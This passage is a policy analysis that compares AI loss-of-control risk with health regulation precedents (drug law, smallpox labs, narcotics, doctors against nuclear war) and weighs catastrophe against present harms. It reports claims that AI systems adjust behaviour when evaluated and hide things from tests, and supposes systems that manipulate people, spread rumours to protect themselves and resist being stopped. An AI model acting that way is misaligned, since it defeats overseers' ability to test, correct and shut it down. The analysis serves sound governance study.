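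A health ministry that took loss of control seriously would still find its usual methods hard to apply, because health regulation relies heavily on testing and an advanced AI system may recognise a test. Machine tests for cigarette tar also gave misleading results, but researchers could find and correct the error. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's statement in Toronto that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for. Safety testing before release, the central requirement of drug law, would then be least reliable for the systems that most need it. Evaluators could compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use, but they would need access to the developer's records.

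Such a system might also interfere with the response. Christiano described how it could recruit human allies, exploit disagreements between governments and companies, and leave the public unsure whether AI or a government abusing it was to blame. Epidemiologists often work amid rumour too, but such a system, unlike a virus, could spread rumours to protect itself.

Drug and product law has mostly improved after disasters. In 1937 more than 100 Americans died after taking a medicine that its maker had dissolved in a poisonous liquid, and the next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. Armitage thinks people probably could not reverse a misaligned system's behaviour once it became autonomous enough. Legislators would therefore have to act before the kind of disaster that usually persuades them, and could not rely on correcting a weak law later.

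The danger can also begin before a developer sells a system. In Patel's interview, Christiano argues that people would have very little chance of controlling some systems even if developers had trained them entirely inside a data centre. The tobacco convention's main tools apply only once a product reaches the public, but other health rules cover laboratories. The last person known to have died of smallpox, in 1978, was a photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school who caught a strain that scientists were studying on the floor below.

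Jecker and colleagues suggest applying a standard formula from hazard analysis, in which risk equals hazard × exposure × vulnerability. Tobacco control works mainly by reducing exposure, because people who never smoke and avoid other people's smoke avoid nearly all the danger. An AI system beyond human control would endanger people who had never used it, so governments would have to reduce the hazard instead. Researchers would also have no unexposed group for comparison, as in a population where everyone smoked.

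Finally, officials trained in tobacco control might misread the AI industry's warnings. Health officials learned to distrust what companies told them because cigarette makers denied the danger, but many of the warnings about AI come from people inside the industry. Gibbs (2026) reports in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* that Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's parent foundation, wrote in September that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

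Jecker and colleagues see a conflict of interest when technology leaders dominate the ethics debate, and a company could exaggerate a danger to make its products seem powerful or to win rules that burden its rivals. But a company that admits a danger in its own product is usually more believable than one that denies it. An official who discounted everything the industry said would be right about the denials but might miss an accurate warning. It is better to check the evidence, whoever presents it, as METR did with Anthropic's risk report.

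### Limits on training and inspection

Preventing a loss of control would probably require limits on how companies develop models. According to Constantin, Christiano wants AI laboratories to stop work on better algorithms immediately. In an interview with Patel, he argued that until the laboratories can protect their models and research from theft, a rival country could steal them partway through a rapid advance, making it too risky for the laboratories to slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong.

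To enforce a limit on training, an international body would have to know where the specialised chips were, enter the data centres and work out what the chips were doing. Companies use much the same hardware to train models as to answer customers' questions, so inspectors would need more than a count of chips. They would need usage records that companies treat as trade secrets. A pause in work on algorithms would be even harder to verify, because a small team can test an idea on a fraction of the chips that a large training run needs.

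The International Health Regulations contain nothing like this. States report on themselves, and WHO's experts cannot enter a country without its government's consent. A few other health rules come closer:

- Only two laboratories, in the American city of Atlanta and the Russian town of Koltsovo, may keep smallpox virus. WHO sends inspectors to both, and a WHO committee reviews their research on the live virus.
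- Under the 1961 drug convention, each state estimates the narcotics it needs for medicine and science, and its manufacture and imports may not exceed that total. An international board checks the figures and can recommend that other countries stop trading with a state that breaks the rules.
- From 2014 to 2017 the US government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza and two other viruses more dangerous. It did not wait for an outbreak from such an experiment.

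All three are useful precedents for limiting an activity before it does harm, but none would be easy to extend to AI. The smallpox rules cover one virus with almost no commercial value. Narcotics are physical goods that officials can weigh, but anyone with a copy of an AI model can copy it again. The American pause covered only government-funded research, and private companies fund most advanced AI. The Biological Weapons Convention covers a danger closer to catastrophic AI, but it has no inspectors because negotiations on a verification system collapsed in 2001. Nuclear inspection remains a better model for AI than anything in health law.

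Chinese emergency planning offers another way to describe the danger. Chinese guidance on AI safety now names preventing loss of control as a principle of governance, according to Zhang and colleagues. They favor measures that prevent harm, like fire-resistant building codes, over measures that limit it, like fire escapes. A voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, sets "yellow lines" that call for extra precautions and "red lines" that can stop a model's development or release. The EU's code of practice lists loss of control among four severe risks and asks companies to define at least one risk level higher than any their current models have reached.

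Emergency planners can treat loss of control as one hazard among many without first showing that it is a health problem. The weak point of schemes that rely on testing is that developers run most of the tests, and a capable system might hide what the tests are meant to find.

### Doctors on AI and nuclear war

A minority of health writers include the worst risks. Federspiel, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence*, described how AI could damage health through the control and manipulation of people, autonomous weapons, and the loss of work. They treated self-improving AGI separately, as a threat to everyone. BMJ Group's *Doctors and public health experts join calls for halt to AI R&D* presented the article as a call to stop AI research until governments regulate it, but Becker's Hospital Review's *AI may pose 'existential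 threat,' physicians warn in BMJ* reports that the doctors wanted a narrower moratorium, on "self-improving artificial general intelligence". The 2023 article argues from existing literature and offers no new data on how likely such a threat is.

Two of the five authors, Ruth Mitchell and Carlos Umaña, were leaders of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which the American cardiologist Bernard Lown and his Soviet colleague Yevgeny Chazov founded in 1980. Its members described what a nuclear explosion would do to a city and its hospitals, and concluded that prevention was the only medical response because doctors could offer no useful treatment afterwards. The movement won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985.

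Armitage proposes a similar coalition for advanced AI. He divides the threat into misuse, such as attacks on hospital systems or engineered pathogens, and misalignment, in which a system pursues its goals in harmful ways and resists attempts to stop it. His example of misalignment is an AI system that forcibly sterilises women to reduce deaths in pregnancy. He thinks health professionals would bring public trust, international networks and experience of explaining risks.

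The research he suggests for this coalition covers biological threats, health misinformation and the effects of automation on mental health. He suggests no research on loss of control, though he wants doctors to explain AI safety researchers' work to politicians and the public. This division of labour is realistic because doctors know what a pathogen does to a body but have no special knowledge of whether a model is deceiving its developers.

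Faerron Guzmán also warns that AI that does not share human goals could disrupt supply chains, utilities and even the control of nuclear weapons. He cites the early HIV epidemic to argue that slow international coordination hurts poor countries most. These countries would face the same danger from an uncontrolled AI system as the countries that built it, but would have much less say in how its developers worked.

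The anti-nuclear precedent is partly encouraging. Doctors on both sides of the Cold War found common ground on a subject that divided their governments, and WHO's members adopted their view of the danger. But those doctors could point to real injuries from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, while doctors warning about loss of control would have to describe events that have never happened, to politicians who have heard many such predictions about technology.

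The nuclear case also shows the limits of a health institution's authority. In 1993 the World Health Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether using nuclear weapons would break international law. In 1996 the court refused to answer. It accepted that WHO could deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons, but held that the legality of their use was outside WHO's competence and that disarmament was a matter for the United Nations. On the same day, the court answered a similar question from the UN General Assembly.

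An attempt to limit AI model training through WHO could meet the same objection, since a model's effect on health does not make its development a health matter. The doctors' movement later started the campaign that led to the 2017 UN treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. A similar campaign on AI might win signatures from many countries but not from the United States or China.

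### Whether talk of catastrophe hides present harm

Some people who work on health and ethics have the opposite worry. Jecker and colleagues argue that headlines about extinction draw attention away from biased algorithms, false medical information and lost privacy, and that the people these problems harm most already have the least power. They still want governments to weigh existential risk from AI, but alongside nuclear weapons, climate change and drug-resistant infections. They find it inconsistent to halt AI development over a risk of extinction while doing little about those other threats.

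*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) assesses the argument that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms. For this to be true, such talk would have to cause effects such as more hype and investment or a larger role for technology executives, and those effects would have to reduce work on present harms. The paper finds these causal claims weak. For example, the success of ChatGPT explains the growth in investment more simply than warnings of extinction do. The paper concedes that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could distract from current harms.

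Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of catastrophic AI risk distracts people from present harms. In three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, they showed some participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk and others headlines about its present harms or benefits. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that the catastrophic headlines raised fears of catastrophe but did not make people less worried about discrimination or job losses. Participants remained more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe. The experiments measured only the immediate effect of headlines on individuals, so they cannot show how years of such coverage might affect a ministry's budget.

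*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) sets the same limit and does not settle whether talk of future risks affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas have made documented harms less visible.

California and New York have each legislated on both advanced AI and companion chatbots, which is some evidence against a strict trade-off between the two. But a treaty body has much less capacity than a large state legislature. Many poor countries send only a few delegates to the tobacco convention's conference. A team that small could not follow technical talks on chip inspection and chatbot testing at the same time, so each subject could crowd out the other.

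Campaigners have a reason to start with present harms. According to *From catastrophic to concrete*, a paper that the Centre for Future Generations published with two partners, communication about existential risk has not produced sustained public mobilisation, while concern about AI rises when people hear about nearer harms such as lost jobs. A health framing might therefore win support that warnings of extinction cannot. But parents who campaign for limits on companion chatbots do not necessarily support data centre inspections, and a government could meet all their demands without regulating how advanced models are trained.
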